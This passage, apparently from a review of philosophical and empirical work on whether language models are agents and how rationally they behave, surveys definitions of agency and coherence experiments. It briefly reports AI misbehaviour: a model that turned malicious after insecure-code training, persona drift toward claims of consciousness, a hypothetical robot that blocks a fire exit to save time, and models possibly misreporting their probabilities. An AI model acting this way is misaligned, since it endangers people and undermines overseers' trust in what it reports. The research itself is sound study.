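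AlexNet, a network that sorts images into 1,000 categories, meets the criterion. Photographs of pandas produce a certain pattern of activity in it, and training strengthened the connection between that pattern and the label "panda" because the pattern occurred when the photographs showed pandas. Butlin considers this a flaw in the criterion, because AlexNet performs a function, as a heart does, but doesn't pursue any goal.

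What AlexNet's training lacks, in his view, is sensitivity to instrumental value, which is the value an output has because of what it makes possible later. AlexNet's label for one image has no effect on which image comes next, and the feedback concerns only that label. He contrasts it with DQN, a network that learned to play Atari games from the screen and the score. A move that earns no points may still be needed to reach a position where points are available. DQN can learn such moves because it estimates Q(s, a), the total reward to expect after taking action a in state s. After each action, the learning algorithm shifts this estimate in the direction of

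R + γQ(s′, a′) − Q(s, a).

R is the reward just received, s′ is the new state, and a′ is the action with the highest estimate in that state. The number γ, between 0 and 1, determines the weight given to later rewards.

Suppose the delivery robot loses 1 point for collecting a key from the front desk and earns 20 for using it to make a delivery. All estimates start at 0, γ is 1, and the algorithm changes each estimate by the full amount in the formula, although real systems change it by a fraction of that amount. On the first trip, the estimate for collecting the key falls to −1 and the estimate for using it rises to 20. On the second trip, the formula changes the estimate for collecting the key by −1 + 20 − (−1) = 20, raising it from −1 to 19. The robot has learned to collect the key because of the delivery that follows, although collecting it earns nothing in itself.

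On Butlin's "instrumental view", a system is an agent if and only if it produces some of its outputs selectively, in response to its inputs, through a process that includes learning and is sensitive to instrumental value. The process must use information about how outputs affect later inputs, and its function must be to increase some kind of feedback over a whole episode.

This definition excludes the robot with the planner, the clearest reasoner among the earlier examples, if its programmers supplied the map and the probabilities, because it has learned nothing. It also excludes some systems that learn from reward, such as those that solve "multi-armed bandit" problems. In these problems, a system repeatedly picks from several options with unknown payoffs, and its choice does not change the situation it faces next. The trained robot's network solves a bandit problem if it only picks route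 A or B and a fixed program does the driving, but it qualifies as an agent if it steers at every corner.

Butlin holds that DQN is still an agent after engineers have stopped training it, since its past learning still explains its moves. But he thinks a network trained by supervised learning to copy all of DQN's moves would not be an agent. He accepts that two systems can behave alike and differ in agency because, on his account, a system's history determines what counts as success for it, much as natural selection determines the function of a heart. He adds that a theory based only on what happens at the moment of choice would struggle to distinguish DQN from AlexNet, since neither does much reasoning before it produces an output. His account is a reasonable way to explain why a system behaves as it does, but it is less useful for predicting or controlling the copy, which will make the same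 moves as DQN despite its different history.

Language models go through both kinds of training. Predicting text is much like supervised learning, because the model's guess does not affect which word comes next in the training text. Butlin concluded in 2022 that models with only this training are not agents. They can write long passages by taking their own words as input, but they were not trained to choose words for what those words would make possible later.

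Reinforcement learning can change that conclusion, depending on what counts as one output. Suppose a model writes an answer and a person scores it. If the whole answer is one output, the model has solved a bandit problem. If each word is an output, every word changes the input for the next, and training rewards words for their contribution to the whole answer. Training on long tasks removes this ambiguity. A model that learns to repair software runs a command, reads the result and chooses another command, and its reward depends on whether the program works at the end. It can learn to run a diagnostic command that only shows where the fault is. Such a model is an agent by Butlin's definition, though not everything it writes is an action. Running the diagnostic command probably is an action, but the command's spelling may still come from text prediction alone.

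### Predicting a system as if it were rational

Daniel Dennett distinguished three ways to predict what a thing will do. One can apply the laws of physics to its parts, assume that it will work as its designer intended, or take the intentional stance, which Newell compared with the knowledge level. Taking the intentional stance means working out what the thing ought to believe and want in its situation, and predicting that it will act rationally on those beliefs and desires. Someone playing against a chess program has little choice but to take this stance, because the program's calculations are far too long to follow.

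Interpretationists use this method of prediction to define what it is to have beliefs and desires. Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman proposed in 2025 that a system has particular beliefs and desires if and only if the hypothesis that it is rational and has them predicts its actions well enough. Smolin and Wilder (2026) quote this definition in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* and turn it into a statistical test. On this view, it doesn't matter whether the system learned from labelled examples, learned from reward or had all its rules built in.

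Whether a thermostat counts as an agent depends on what "well enough" means. An observer can predict that it will turn the heating on by supposing that it wants the room to be at 20 degrees and believes the room is colder. If someone holds a candle next to it, the observer can suppose that it now believes the room is warm, and correctly predict that it will turn the heating off. These predictions are almost perfect, but "the switch closes below 20 degrees" gives the same predictions and is simpler. Dennett did not think there was a sharp line here. In his essay "True Believers" (1981), he imagined adding to a thermostat, for instance by giving it eyes to notice shivering occupants and the ability to buy its own fuel. Each addition makes it harder to describe the thermostat by its switches and more useful to describe it by its beliefs.

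*Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026) reports that Goldstein and Lederman require an interpretation to be powerful and tractable as well as accurate, so it should predict a lot from a fairly simple set of beliefs and desires. An interpretation of a thermostat has little power because there are only two actions to predict. Anyone who denies that thermostats have beliefs can raise the standard for power enough to exclude them, but the definition doesn't include a threshold.

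The definition can also assign the robot a different goal from the one Butlin's account gives it. Suppose the robot learned to collect keys in a building where every door was locked, and now works in one where the doors stand open. If it still stops at the desk every morning, the hypothesis that it wants keys predicts its behaviour better than the hypothesis that it wants quick deliveries. On Butlin's account, the robot's goal is still the reward from its training, and it is pursuing that goal badly.

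Block's machine, with its stored conversations, would meet the interpretationist definition for an hour. Philosophers who find this unacceptable usually add a condition about what happens inside the system. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein examine a language model's internal representations as well as its dispositions to act.

According to interpretationism, a system has beliefs only if assuming that it is rational predicts its actions, so it must be fairly rational to have any beliefs at all. A model that contradicted itself at random would not be an agent at all, even an irrational one, because no set of beliefs and desires would predict what it did. Experiments that find incoherence in a language model can therefore count against its agency as well as its rationality.

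### Changing the effects of an action

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions had different effects. A policy is the rule that determines which action a system takes in each situation. The paper gives the example of a rock that happens to be exactly the right size to block a pipe. The rock is not an agent by this definition, because it would not adapt if the pipe were wider.

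When the caretaker locks the door so often that route A becomes faster, the delivery robot with the planner switches to A once somebody corrects the stored probability. The robot still counts as an agent even though it has to be told about the change, because Kenton and colleagues expect even people to adapt only if they are suitably informed. The robot with the trained network keeps taking B, so the network by itself is not an agent. But if its developers repeated the training in the changed building, they would get a network that takes A, so the training process is an agent.

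A thermostat likewise counts as an agent when considered together with its design process. If somebody modified the heater so that it cooled the room, an existing thermostat would still turn it on when the room was cold, but designers who knew about the change would have built the thermostat differently. Kenton and colleagues take this to show that simple agents often owe much of their goal-directedness to the process that created them.

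Similar experiments can reveal what an agent's goal is. Suppose training rewards the robot for short trips. If the developers rewarded long trips instead, training in the original building would produce a robot that takes A, which is two minutes slower on average, so the robot's policy depends on the reward. If they gave the same reward for every trip, changes to the door would no longer affect the policy, so travel time matters only as a means to the reward. If a person carried the parcel whatever the robot did, changes to the reward would not affect the policy either, because the robot's choice would not affect the reward.

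The method can distinguish a side effect from influence that serves a goal. A video recommender may change its users' opinions even though its training did not favour that result. But Kenton and colleagues call the influence goal-directed if training would have produced different recommendations had the videos affected people's opinions differently.

The proof that the procedure correctly finds all the decisions and goals in a system assumes, among other things, that every agent maximises its expected utility. The full guarantee therefore does not cover the imperfect agents that people most need to identify. With weaker assumptions, the procedure still finds an agent's decisions but may also label other things as decisions. The results also depend on which variables the researcher includes. If the researcher leaves out the reward, the procedure labels travel time as the goal. If a person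 and a helper robot share exactly the same goal, the procedure treats them as one agent.

The causal definition also does not make Butlin's distinction between supervised and reinforcement learning. Kenton and colleagues analyse a system in which an "actor" chooses actions and a "critic" estimates the reward for each. The critic counts as an agent whose goal is to make accurate estimates. By the same reasoning, the process that trained AlexNet is an agent, since it would have produced different labels if its developers had measured error differently.

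A language model can adapt even though its weights are frozen while people use it, because its behavior depends partly on what it reads. If a user tells a capable model that the command for restarting a server now erases the server, the model will probably choose another command. That would be adapting to a change in the effects of its action, without retraining. A running language model can therefore meet the causal definition of an agent for changes that it can read about or discover, even if it fails for others.

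| System, after any training | Did it learn outputs for their later effects? | Does assuming rationality predict it? | Would it adapt if its actions had different effects? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | No. Its makers fixed its responses. | Yes, but a description of the switch does as well. | No. Its designers would have adapted it. |
| AlexNet | No. Its labels do not affect later images. | Yes, but "it gives the likeliest label" does as well. | No, unless it is retrained. |
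| Robot with a planner and a supplied map | No. It has learned nothing. | Yes, given its stored information. | Yes, once somebody updates that information. |
| Robot whose network steers at every corner | Yes. | Yes, as long as the building stays the same. | No, unless it is retrained. |
| Language model trained only to predict text | No. | Poorly across different texts, sometimes well within one. | Only if the text in front of it leads it to. |
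| Language model trained on long tasks | Yes, for some of its outputs. | Often within a task. | Often, if it can find out about the change. |

No row has a plain yes in every column, though the model trained on long tasks comes closest. The three approaches largely agree that such a model is an agent, and anyone who denies this needs a further reason.

### Two reasons to deny that language models are agents

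Richard Sutton, one of the founders of modern reinforcement learning, follows the computer scientist John McCarthy in treating intelligence as the computational part of the ability to achieve goals. In a September 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he argued that predicting the next word is not a goal, because a correct prediction does not change the world or even affect which word comes next. Butlin had made nearly the same argument three years earlier. Both are right about the first stage of training, but the argument does not apply to models that have since learned from reward on long tasks. When such a model edits a file, it changes what it will read next, and its reward depends on the resulting state of the program.

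Sutton also objected that language models do not learn from experience as animals do, by acting and seeing what happens. Training on long tasks does include this kind of learning, but it usually stops before people use the model. After that, the model loses what it learns in a conversation when the conversation ends, unless the system stores notes. This is a serious limitation for an assistant, which can keep repeating the same mistake. Whether it counts against agency depends on the definition, since Butlin's allows an agent to stop learning, while the causal definition requires at least some capacity to adapt.

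In *Agents without Agency*, Timaite and Castelle reject the assumption, shared by all three definitions, that agency is a property of an individual system. Drawing on sociology and linguistic anthropology, they argue that agency is a status that people attribute to others in particular social settings. In one study they cite, only some people treated a chatbot as an agent after interacting with it. In some languages, including Samoan, the grammar gives clues about whom the speaker regards as the active party. Timaite and Castelle therefore consider it nonsensical to claim that AI models have "increasing agency". They also suspect a motive for such claims, because a company can avoid blame for what its product does if the public regards the product as the agent.

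People's disagreement about whether a chatbot is an agent is evidence about how people attribute agency, but they may still be right or wrong about the chatbot itself. Once researchers have chosen the variables, whether a robot changes its route when the door changes does not depend on who is watching. Researchers can also count how many such changes a system adapts to, and that number can increase whether or not they call it agency. Kenton and colleagues' verdicts on agency give Timaite and Castelle some support, because those verdicts depend on how a researcher models the system and on whether the model includes the people who built it.

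The point about blame is stronger. None of the three definitions implies that an agent is responsible for what it does. If the delivery robot learns to block a fire exit because that saves ten seconds, it may be an agent by Butlin's definition, but the developers chose to reward only speed.

### The model, the conversation or the persona

So far "the model" has stood for a single thing, but a company may use one set of weights to hold many thousands of conversations at once, on computers in several cities. The agent might be the weights, one of the conversations, or one of the computers. The philosopher David Chalmers argues in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models* that people talk to "quasi-agents" with quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires. He uses the prefix to describe a system in terms of beliefs without claiming that it has real ones. He identifies these quasi-agents with virtual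 entities tied to the memory of a conversation, rather than with abstract models or hardware.

His reasons, as Beckmann and Butlin report them, are partly practical. A model is an abstract function that does not change during a conversation, and it behaves so differently in different conditions that no coherent set of beliefs and desires fits it. Hardware is no better a candidate, because servers in New York, Texas and California may each process one message from the same conversation while also working on other people's. That leaves the model as it runs in a single conversation, wherever the computing happens, which Beckmann and Butlin call the virtual instance. Because a company may switch to a different model partway through a conversation, Chalmers prefers the "thread", a series of virtual instances that each take over the conversation from the one before. Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra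 Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, complains that Chalmers concentrates on these mechanics and leaves out phenomenology, the study of what experience is like. That omission matters less for rational agency, since none of the three definitions mentions experience.

The philosopher Jonathan Birch denies that any agent lasts through a conversation. He argues that little connects one step of the computation to the next apart from the transcript and the shared weights. Beckmann and Butlin reply that much more passes between steps. As a model processes each word fragment, it stores lists of numbers that later steps can look up, which links the earlier step to the later ones. In Llama 3 70B, a fairly small model by current standards, 64,000 of these links feed into the prediction at the 101st fragment. They can carry something like a plan. When Anthropic researchers asked Claude for a line to rhyme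 with "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", a pattern for "rabbit" became active before the model started the line and influenced the words leading up to the rhyme.

Birch could answer that the stored numbers follow from the transcript and the weights. Beckmann and Butlin explain that when a conversation moves to another server, the new server usually recomputes the numbers from the transcript and gets nearly the same result. The prediction of what the system will do next is the same whether the plan for "rabbit" survived the move or the second server rebuilt it. A new model taking over makes more difference, since it might read "His hunger" and plan to finish the line with "habit". In that case, Beckmann and Butlin conclude that one mind has replaced another, whereas Chalmers counts a single thread.

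They also take seriously the persona, a candidate that Chalmers considered but did not favour. A persona, in their sense, is a stable set of dispositions that people can recognise as a character with its own beliefs, values and traits. The helpful assistant is one example. Another appeared by accident when researchers trained a model to write insecure code and it began to express malicious views on unrelated subjects. Long conversations can also shift a model from the assistant to a character that claims to be conscious.

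Beckmann and Butlin tested how such a character persists. They gave the model Qwen 3 32B a conversation in which it had come to speak in this way. They then left the text unchanged and shifted only the numbers stored for the model's own earlier words, by about 15 per cent towards the assistant. When they asked "who are you?" ten times, the model called itself a "ghost in the machine" every time without the shift and a "language model" every time with it. The result is preliminary and comes from one model, but it suggests that the persona depends partly on the stored numbers.

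If a persona is an agent, a conversation that drifts from one persona to another contains two agents, one after the other. The usual objection is that people survive changes of character. Phineas Gage, a railway worker, became impulsive and rude after an iron rod passed through his brain in 1848, but most people would say that he was the same man. He also kept his memories, just as a new persona has access to everything the previous one said. Beckmann and Butlin admit that this objection counts against the persona view. Their measurements raise another difficulty, because the persona seemed to be inactive while the model processed the user's messages. If an agent existed only while its persona was active, it would therefore stop existing each time the model processed a message.

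The best candidate depends partly on the definition of an agent. Under Butlin's definition, it seems to be the trained network, because its weights carry the effects of past rewards into every conversation. Under interpretationism, it is the conversation or the persona, whichever an observer can predict better. Under the causal definition, the training process is an agent, and so is the running conversation if it can respond to information about the effects of its actions.

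The choice of what to treat as the agent affects what counts as evidence of irrationality. Suppose a model prefers the stairs to the lift in one conversation and the lift to the stairs in another. If the agent is the model, its preferences conflict, but if each conversation contains its own agent, the two agents merely disagree. If experimenters could decide this after seeing the answers, they could explain away any contradiction by adding another agent, just as an observer can explain away a circular preference by redescribing the outcomes. Experimenters therefore have to specify whose choices they are comparing before they test for consistency.

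## How far present language models behave rationally

Most experimenters treat the trained model as the agent. They ask it related questions in separate conversations and check whether the answers conflict. Nearly all these experiments test rationality as consistency, which experimenters can check without knowing the right answers. Andrews (2026), in *Revealed Rationality*, recommends giving the model a single role, such as weather forecaster, for each batch of questions, because answers given in different roles need not agree.

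### Probabilities that do not add up

Suppose a model gives rain tomorrow a probability of 0.6 and no rain a probability of 0.5. As with the tickets on the open and the locked door, a bettor can make a Dutch book against it. If the model buys half a one-dollar ticket on each outcome at those prices, it pays 30 + 25 = 55 cents and gets back 50 cents whatever the weather. (If the two probabilities had added up to less than 1, a bettor could have made a sure profit by buying tickets from the model.)

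In 1937 the mathematician Bruno de Finetti proved that a set of stated probabilities is coherent, meaning that nobody can make a Dutch book (a set of bets that guarantees a loss) against it, if and only if one can assign a probability to every combination of the events, with a total of 1, in a way that agrees with all the stated numbers. If such an assignment exists, every bet at the stated prices has an expected value of zero under it, so no bet can lose in every case. The converse also holds, so if a tester searches all possible combinations of bets and finds no sure loss, no further test of the same answers could show that they are incoherent.

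Simpler checks can miss a conflict. Suppose a model gives probabilities of 0.6 to rain, 0.5 to wind, 0.1 to both and 0.9 to at least one of them. These four numbers are incompatible, although any three of them are compatible. A $1 ticket on rain and another on wind together always pay the same as $1 tickets on "both" and "at least one". The model would pay $1.10 for the first pair and sell the second for $1.00, a sure loss of $0.10. Andrews proposes to score a model by its largest sure loss when the stakes add up to 1, which a computer can find quickly. The score is 0.05 for the first forecast of rain and 0.025 for the forecast of rain and wind.

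Real models fail such tests. In 2024, as Andrews reports, Jian-Qiao Zhu and Thomas Griffiths found systematic incoherence in several families of models. A year later, Daniel Paleka and colleagues found substantial violations even in models that reason at length before they answer. They also found that more consistent forecasters were more accurate, so consistency may be a useful sign of a forecaster's quality before anyone knows the outcomes.

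Coherence also restricts how probabilities change with new evidence. Suppose a forecaster gives rain a probability of 0.2 and expects dark clouds before 90 per cent of rainy days and 20 per cent of dry ones. On seeing dark clouds, the forecaster should raise the probability of rain to 0.18/(0.18 + 0.16), or about 0.53. In "Incoherent Beliefs & Inconsistent Actions in Large Language Models" (November 2025), Arka Pal and colleagues compared the probabilities that models gave after new evidence with those implied by their earlier answers. For some models, the average difference was as large as 30 per cent. By this evidence, language models do not revise their stated probabilities as Bayes's theorem requires. However, Andrews cites work from 2026 in which training on the predictions of a Bayesian program improved them greatly.

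### Whether models act on their stated probabilities

Pal and colleagues also let models bet on events. The models often did not even bet in the direction of their own stated probabilities, and this was true of some that were accurate or well calibrated on the questions themselves. (A forecaster is well calibrated if, for example, events that it gives a probability of 0.7 happen 70 per cent of the time.)

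Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, looked for subtler mismatches in medical decisions. They tested GPT-5 with high and minimal reasoning, DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Scout on 200 sampled patients for each of four problems: heart disease, diabetes, fever in children and crying in children. The model gave the probability that a patient had the condition in one conversation, and in another it diagnosed the condition, ruled it out or declined to decide.

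The main test makes no assumption about the model's preferences. If the probability a model states contains all the information it uses to judge whether patients are ill, then among patients given a 20 per cent chance of heart disease, for example, those it diagnoses should be ill no more often than those it does not. In all 16 combinations of model and problem, the decisions contained some information about the illness that the stated probabilities left out, though usually only a little. Adding the decision to the probability reduced the error in predicting illness by about 15 per cent on average for Llama, and by 5 or 6 per cent for the other three models.

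The decisions mostly followed the stated probabilities. In nine of the 16 combinations, they moved clearly towards diagnosis as the probability rose, and only Llama's decisions about fever clearly broke the pattern. But the same models' probabilities often did not add up when Yamin and colleagues divided patients into subgroups, and the models that did well on one kind of test did not always do well on the other. A model can therefore act on its stated probabilities even if they are incoherent. The tests also cannot rule out deliberate misreporting by a sufficiently sophisticated model.

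Models can also act sensibly on bad estimates. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) offered models a series of nine contracts to solve programming tasks. A model earned a dollar if it succeeded and lost a dollar if it failed, and the researchers picked tasks so that it could solve about half of them. A model that accepted every contract would break even on average, while one that perfectly predicted its own success would average 50 cents per contract offered.

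All the models overestimated their chances of success, even after a run of failures. Given their estimates, however, they decided roughly as an agent that maximises expected utility would. If a model estimates its chance at 80 per cent, it should expect to gain 0.8 − 0.2 = 60 cents by accepting a contract, but if the true chance is 50 per cent, the expected gain is zero. Claude 3.5 Sonnet learned to accept only about half the contracts, and its profits rose. GPT-4.1 hardly changed and earned almost nothing.

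In a separate test on 1,140 programming tasks, newer and larger models were generally no better at telling which tasks they could solve, although the Claude models improved from one version to the next. Barkan and colleagues switched off written reasoning in both experiments because a model could otherwise have solved the task before predicting whether it would. In an earlier study they cite, models predicted their own performance on trivia questions about as accurately as humans did, or more accurately.

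### Choices between baskets

Economists can test whether choices are consistent without asking about probabilities. Suppose apples cost $1 and loaves $2, and a shopper spends $10 on two apples and four loaves. The next day apples cost $2 and loaves $1, and she spends $10 on four apples and two loaves. On each day, the other day's basket would have cost only $8. If she always prefers more food to less, her first purchase shows that she prefers the basket with more bread, because she could have bought the other basket and spent the remaining $2 on extra food. By the same reasoning, her second purchase shows that she prefers the basket with more apples, which contradicts the first.

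The generalised axiom of revealed preference excludes such conflicts, including ones that run through a longer chain of purchases. If the chain shows that basket A is at least as good as basket B, then A must not have been cheaper than B on the day she bought B. In 1967 the economist Sydney Afriat proved that a finite list of purchases satisfies this condition if and only if some utility function explains all of them. The function must rise with the amount of each good, and each purchase must be the best the shopper could afford according to that function. Without the requirement that more is better, a function that valued all baskets equally would explain any purchases.

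Afriat's proof turns the question into a set of inequalities. Let u₁ and u₂ be the utilities of the two baskets, and let λ₁ and λ₂ be positive numbers that express how much an extra dollar was worth to the shopper on each day. Her purchases require

u₂ − u₁ ≤ λ₁(8 − 10) and u₁ − u₂ ≤ λ₂(8 − 10).

Both right-hand sides are negative, but the left-hand sides add up to zero, so no utility function fits.

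The critical cost efficiency index measures how serious a conflict is. The tester counts a purchase as evidence of a preference only if the other basket would have cost no more than a fraction e of what the shopper spent. The index is the largest e at which no conflict remains. It is 1 for someone who satisfies the axiom and 0.8 for this shopper.

In 2023 Yiting Chen and colleagues tested GPT-3.5, an early ChatGPT model, on decisions about risk, the timing of payments, food, and sharing money. Its average index was above 0.997 in all four areas, higher than people's in comparable experiments. The scores also depended on how the questions described the choice. Andrews points out that the tests used only two goods and fairly few budgets, which makes a high score easier to get. A program that always spent half its money on each good would score a perfect 1 without comparing any baskets. The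 result is therefore weak evidence that GPT-3.5 had stable preferences, and it provides little evidence about later models.

A more recent experiment that Andrews cites found that models satisfied the axiom much less often when told to act as a specialist, such as a biotechnology expert. He also describes a stricter test, from 2015 work by Federico Echenique and Kota Saito, that checks whether one set of beliefs and one utility function can together explain someone's investments. As of August 2026, he had found no study that applied it to a language model.

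### The four axioms

Tak and colleagues tested the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms with short questions. To test completeness, they offered $100 today or $105 tomorrow, then swapped the order of the options. A model failed if its choice depended on the order or if it refused to compare the options. To test transitivity, they used sets of three options, such as a lie that saves a life, a truth that leads to a death and a silence that leads to a death. To test continuity, they offered $20 for certain or a gamble between $30 and $10, and raised the chance of $30 from 0 to 100 per cent in steps of five percentage points. A consistent model switches to the gamble and does not switch back. To test independence, they checked whether a model kept its choice between two options when they mixed the same third option into both.

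Models that wrote out their reasoning before answering satisfied the axioms more often than models that did not, across several families and sizes. But the prompts for the continuity and independence tests included an instruction to maximise monetary gain. A model could pass just by following this instruction and comparing average payoffs, so the scores measure its arithmetic and instruction-following more than any preferences of its own.

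Tak and colleagues did not set a goal in their later experiments, but Qwen3-4B, a small model, still tended to choose the option with the highest expected payoff when it reasoned first. It showed little of the loss aversion that typically leads people to refuse a fair coin toss for equal gains and losses. It named lower prices for selling an object than for buying it, whereas people usually do the reverse, and oddly, it asked for less compensation for longer delays. Qwen3-8B, which has twice as many parameters, asked for more compensation for longer delays, as is normal.

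A model's reasoning did not always determine its answer. In one example, Qwen3-8B had to choose between $20 and $30. It reasoned at length that it could not receive money and concluded that it should reply "Indifferent", but then chose the $30.

Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025) used a much broader concept of rationality in *Rationality Check! Benchmarking the Rationality of Large Language Models*. Their benchmark combines psychological questionnaires, logic puzzles, tests for common biases, economic decisions and games. They found that models were fairly rational overall, that larger ones did better, and that models did better in realistic situations than in abstract ones. Some of the models' answers resembled those of humans and others were very different. Groups of models cooperated more than groups of people.

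A high score on this benchmark does not always indicate consistency. Models score higher for betraying their partner in a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betrayal but both would do better by cooperating. A model whose preferences include the other player's winnings could cooperate without violating any axiom.

### Utilities fitted to forced choices

In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mantas Mazeika and colleagues looked for preferences that nobody had specified in the prompt. They made models choose between pairs of outcomes and fitted a number to each outcome, with a larger gap between two numbers meaning that the model would choose the higher-numbered outcome more often. If a model had chosen at random or in circles, no set of numbers would have predicted its choices well. The fit was better for more capable models, and the researchers concluded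 that models' values become more coherent as the models become more capable.

A model forced to choose will answer even if it has no preference, and its answer may depend on the format of the question. Later in 2025, Ariba Khan, Stephen Casper and Dylan Hadfield-Menell reported in "Randomness, Not Representation" that the preferences of leading models were highly unstable across different ways of presenting the same choice. Ajavi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, varied the parameters of Mazeika's forced choices. (If the parameter is a sum of money, for example, a model that prefers $1,000 to some outcome should also prefer $2,000 to it.) They concluded that earlier work may have overstated models' coherence, although models were less incoherent when they had time to reason.

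Both findings could be correct. A larger model may answer questions in one format more consistently than a smaller one and still change its answers when the format changes. In that case, the fitted numbers predict its choices well in that format but are a weak basis for claims about its values. Such claims need numbers that also predict its choices when the question is put differently.

### One belief behind sixteen answers

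Smolin and Wilder centred their experiment on this kind of prediction, but applied it to beliefs. They tested nine models, from the small Gemma 3 4B to GPT-5.6 Terra, on three kinds of case, with 500 cases of each kind. Each case had an unknown yes-or-no fact: whether a patient had chronic kidney disease, whether a player in Werewolf (a game about finding the hidden enemies in a group) was a werewolf, or whether one condition of a social science experiment had a higher average result than the other.

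The models answered 16 questions about each case. Three asked for the probability, as a number, as one of five ranges, and as one of five phrases from "very unlikely" to "very likely". One asked for a simple decision, such as whether to screen the patient. The remaining 12 asked for a decision on stated terms, with four sets of terms in each of three framings:

| Rule: act if the probability is at least | Bet: points won if yes, points lost if no | Cost of missing a case, compared with a false alarm |
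|---|---|---|
| 33.3% | 2 won, 1 lost | 2 times |
| 20% | 4 won, 1 lost | 4 times |
| 10% | 9 won, 1 lost | 9 times |
| 5% | 19 won, 1 lost | 19 times |

The right decision is the same for all three entries in each row. A bet that wins r points or loses one is worth taking if r × p is greater than 1 − p, that is, if p is greater than 1/(r + 1). The same calculation applies to the costs. A model that gives a patient a 15 per cent chance of kidney disease should therefore act under the terms in the bottom two rows but not the top two, whichever framing it is given.

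Smolin and Wilder assumed that all 16 answers depended on a single hidden number z between 0 and 1, the model's degree of belief about that case, together with some randomness. For a yes-or-no decision, the probability P that the model acts follows

log(P/(1 − P)) = a + b × log(z/(1 − z)), with b above 0.

The constants a and b can vary between questions. Together they determine the degree of belief at which the model becomes more likely to act than not, and b determines how sharply it switches. Requiring b to be positive means that a stronger belief in kidney disease can never make the model less likely to screen for it. Without such restrictions, a single number could encode any behaviour, so a good fit would be uninformative.

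They estimated the constants from some of the cases and tested the predictions on the rest. For each test case, they inferred z from the three probability answers alone and used it to predict the 13 decisions. They also inferred z from the decisions and used it to predict the probability answers. They measured accuracy with the concordance index, the share of pairs of cases that the predictions put in the right order, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. For highly capable models, the index was between 0.8 and 0.95, and the predictions accounted for 60 to 90 per cent of the variation in the answers. The fit was much worse for weaker models and broadly improved with general capability. Adding a second hidden number did not detectably improve the predictions.

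In a harder test, they predicted a kind of decision they had left out when fitting the constants. For example, they might use rules and costs for patients and werewolves to predict bets on social science experiments. The predictions stayed accurate for the strongest models but became much less accurate for the weaker ones.

Weaker models also reacted to framing, often needing a higher degree of belief to accept a bet than to make an equivalent decision described differently. The strongest models showed little of this difference. Smolin and Wilder do not call it irrational, since a risk-averse person might also be reluctant to bet. For the best models, a single stated probability achieved more than 90 per cent of the predictive performance of all the other answers combined.

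These results are much more favourable than those of Pal and colleagues. Smolin and Wilder included newer models and tested them on single decisions, mostly with the terms in the prompt, instead of in a market or a conversation where evidence arrives over time. Their main test is also more lenient because each question has its own constants, so a model that always demands too high a probability before it bets can still fit well. A direct comparison of its bets with its stated probabilities would count against it.

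Another experiment was designed to test whether a belief belongs to the model or to a particular conversation. Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2 each wrote five pieces of reasoning about the same case, then gave a probability five times after each one. About half of the variation in the probabilities depended on which piece of reasoning came before. Probabilities given after one piece of reasoning still predicted decisions made after another to some extent, but predictions were usually better when both followed the same piece. So part of what a model acts on is common to all its conversations, and part forms as it reasons.

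Smolin and Wilder conclude that it is useful to describe highly capable models as having beliefs, at least in situations like these. They acknowledge that a sceptic could accept every result and still deny that the models believe anything. A hospital's risk calculator, which computes one score from a patient's age and blood pressure and compares it with a threshold, would fit their equation perfectly. The prompts also asked for reasoning before each answer, so a strong model may have estimated the probability each time, written it down and compared it with the stated terms. It would then be reaching similar estimates by a reliable method, without needing a stored belief about the patient.

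The experiment also tested the models' beliefs far more than their preferences, because 12 of the 13 decisions came with a rule, payoffs or costs. A good fit does not mean that the beliefs are true, since a model could be wrong about every patient and still be predictable from one number. Smolin and Wilder note that people also give contradictory answers when the framing changes, but they did not ask people the 16 questions, so the experiment does not show whether the best models are more coherent than a doctor would be on the same cases.

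### Systematic and random errors

A model can also give different answers when someone repeats exactly the same question. In *The Hot Mess of AI* (2026), Alexander Hägele and colleagues separated this from consistent mistakes by dividing a model's error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance.

Bias is the systematic part of error, and variance is the random part. Suppose a trip takes 28 minutes. A robot that always predicts 34 has a squared error of 36, all of it from bias. A robot that predicts 22 half the time and 34 the other half has the same average squared error, but all of it comes from variance, because its average prediction is right. The researchers use the term "error-incoherence" for the share of the error that comes from variance. It is 0 for the first robot and 1 for the second.

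They made the distinction because the two kinds of failure would have different consequences. A powerful system whose errors came mostly from bias might consistently pursue the wrong goal, while one whose errors came mostly from variance would fail in ways more like industrial accidents. They found that variance accounted for a larger share of errors as models reasoned for longer or took more actions. The effect of model size depended on the task, but in several settings this share was higher in larger models than in smaller ones.

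This is consistent with the finding that stronger models are more predictable, because the random share of error can grow while total error shrinks. If a small model has an error of 100, of which 20 is variance, and a large model has an error of 10, of which 6 is variance, the random share rises from 0.2 to 0.6, even though the large model's answers vary less. Similarly, a model may be more consistent with reasoning than without it, even if its remaining errors become more random as the reasoning gets longer.

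The measure also does not indicate whether choices satisfy the axioms. The robot with circular preferences among stairs, lift and ramp violates them, but its choices have no variance if it makes the same ones every time. Another robot might choose at random between two equally good routes, and its choices would vary without violating the axioms.

### What a perfect score would leave open

If a model passed every consistency test researchers gave it, its answers would fit some set of probabilities and some utility function, though new questions could still reveal a conflict. Andrews suggests using the size of the remaining violations to train models as well as to evaluate them, but warns that researchers would first have to decide which axioms a model should satisfy. For instance, expected utility theory rules out a preference for known odds over unknown ones. Qwen3-4B showed this preference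 strongly, and some people consider it sensible when nobody knows the odds.

He also insists that training for coherence cannot replace other ways of judging a model, because the probabilities and utility function that fit its answers "could be terrible". A medical model might treat one unnecessary kidney test as a thousand times worse than one missed case of kidney disease. It would then order the test only for patients whose chance of having the disease was above 99.9 per cent, leaving almost all the sick ones untested. It would still pass a test of coherence if it applied that standard to every patient, however the case was framed.

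## Whether more capable learners must become more rational

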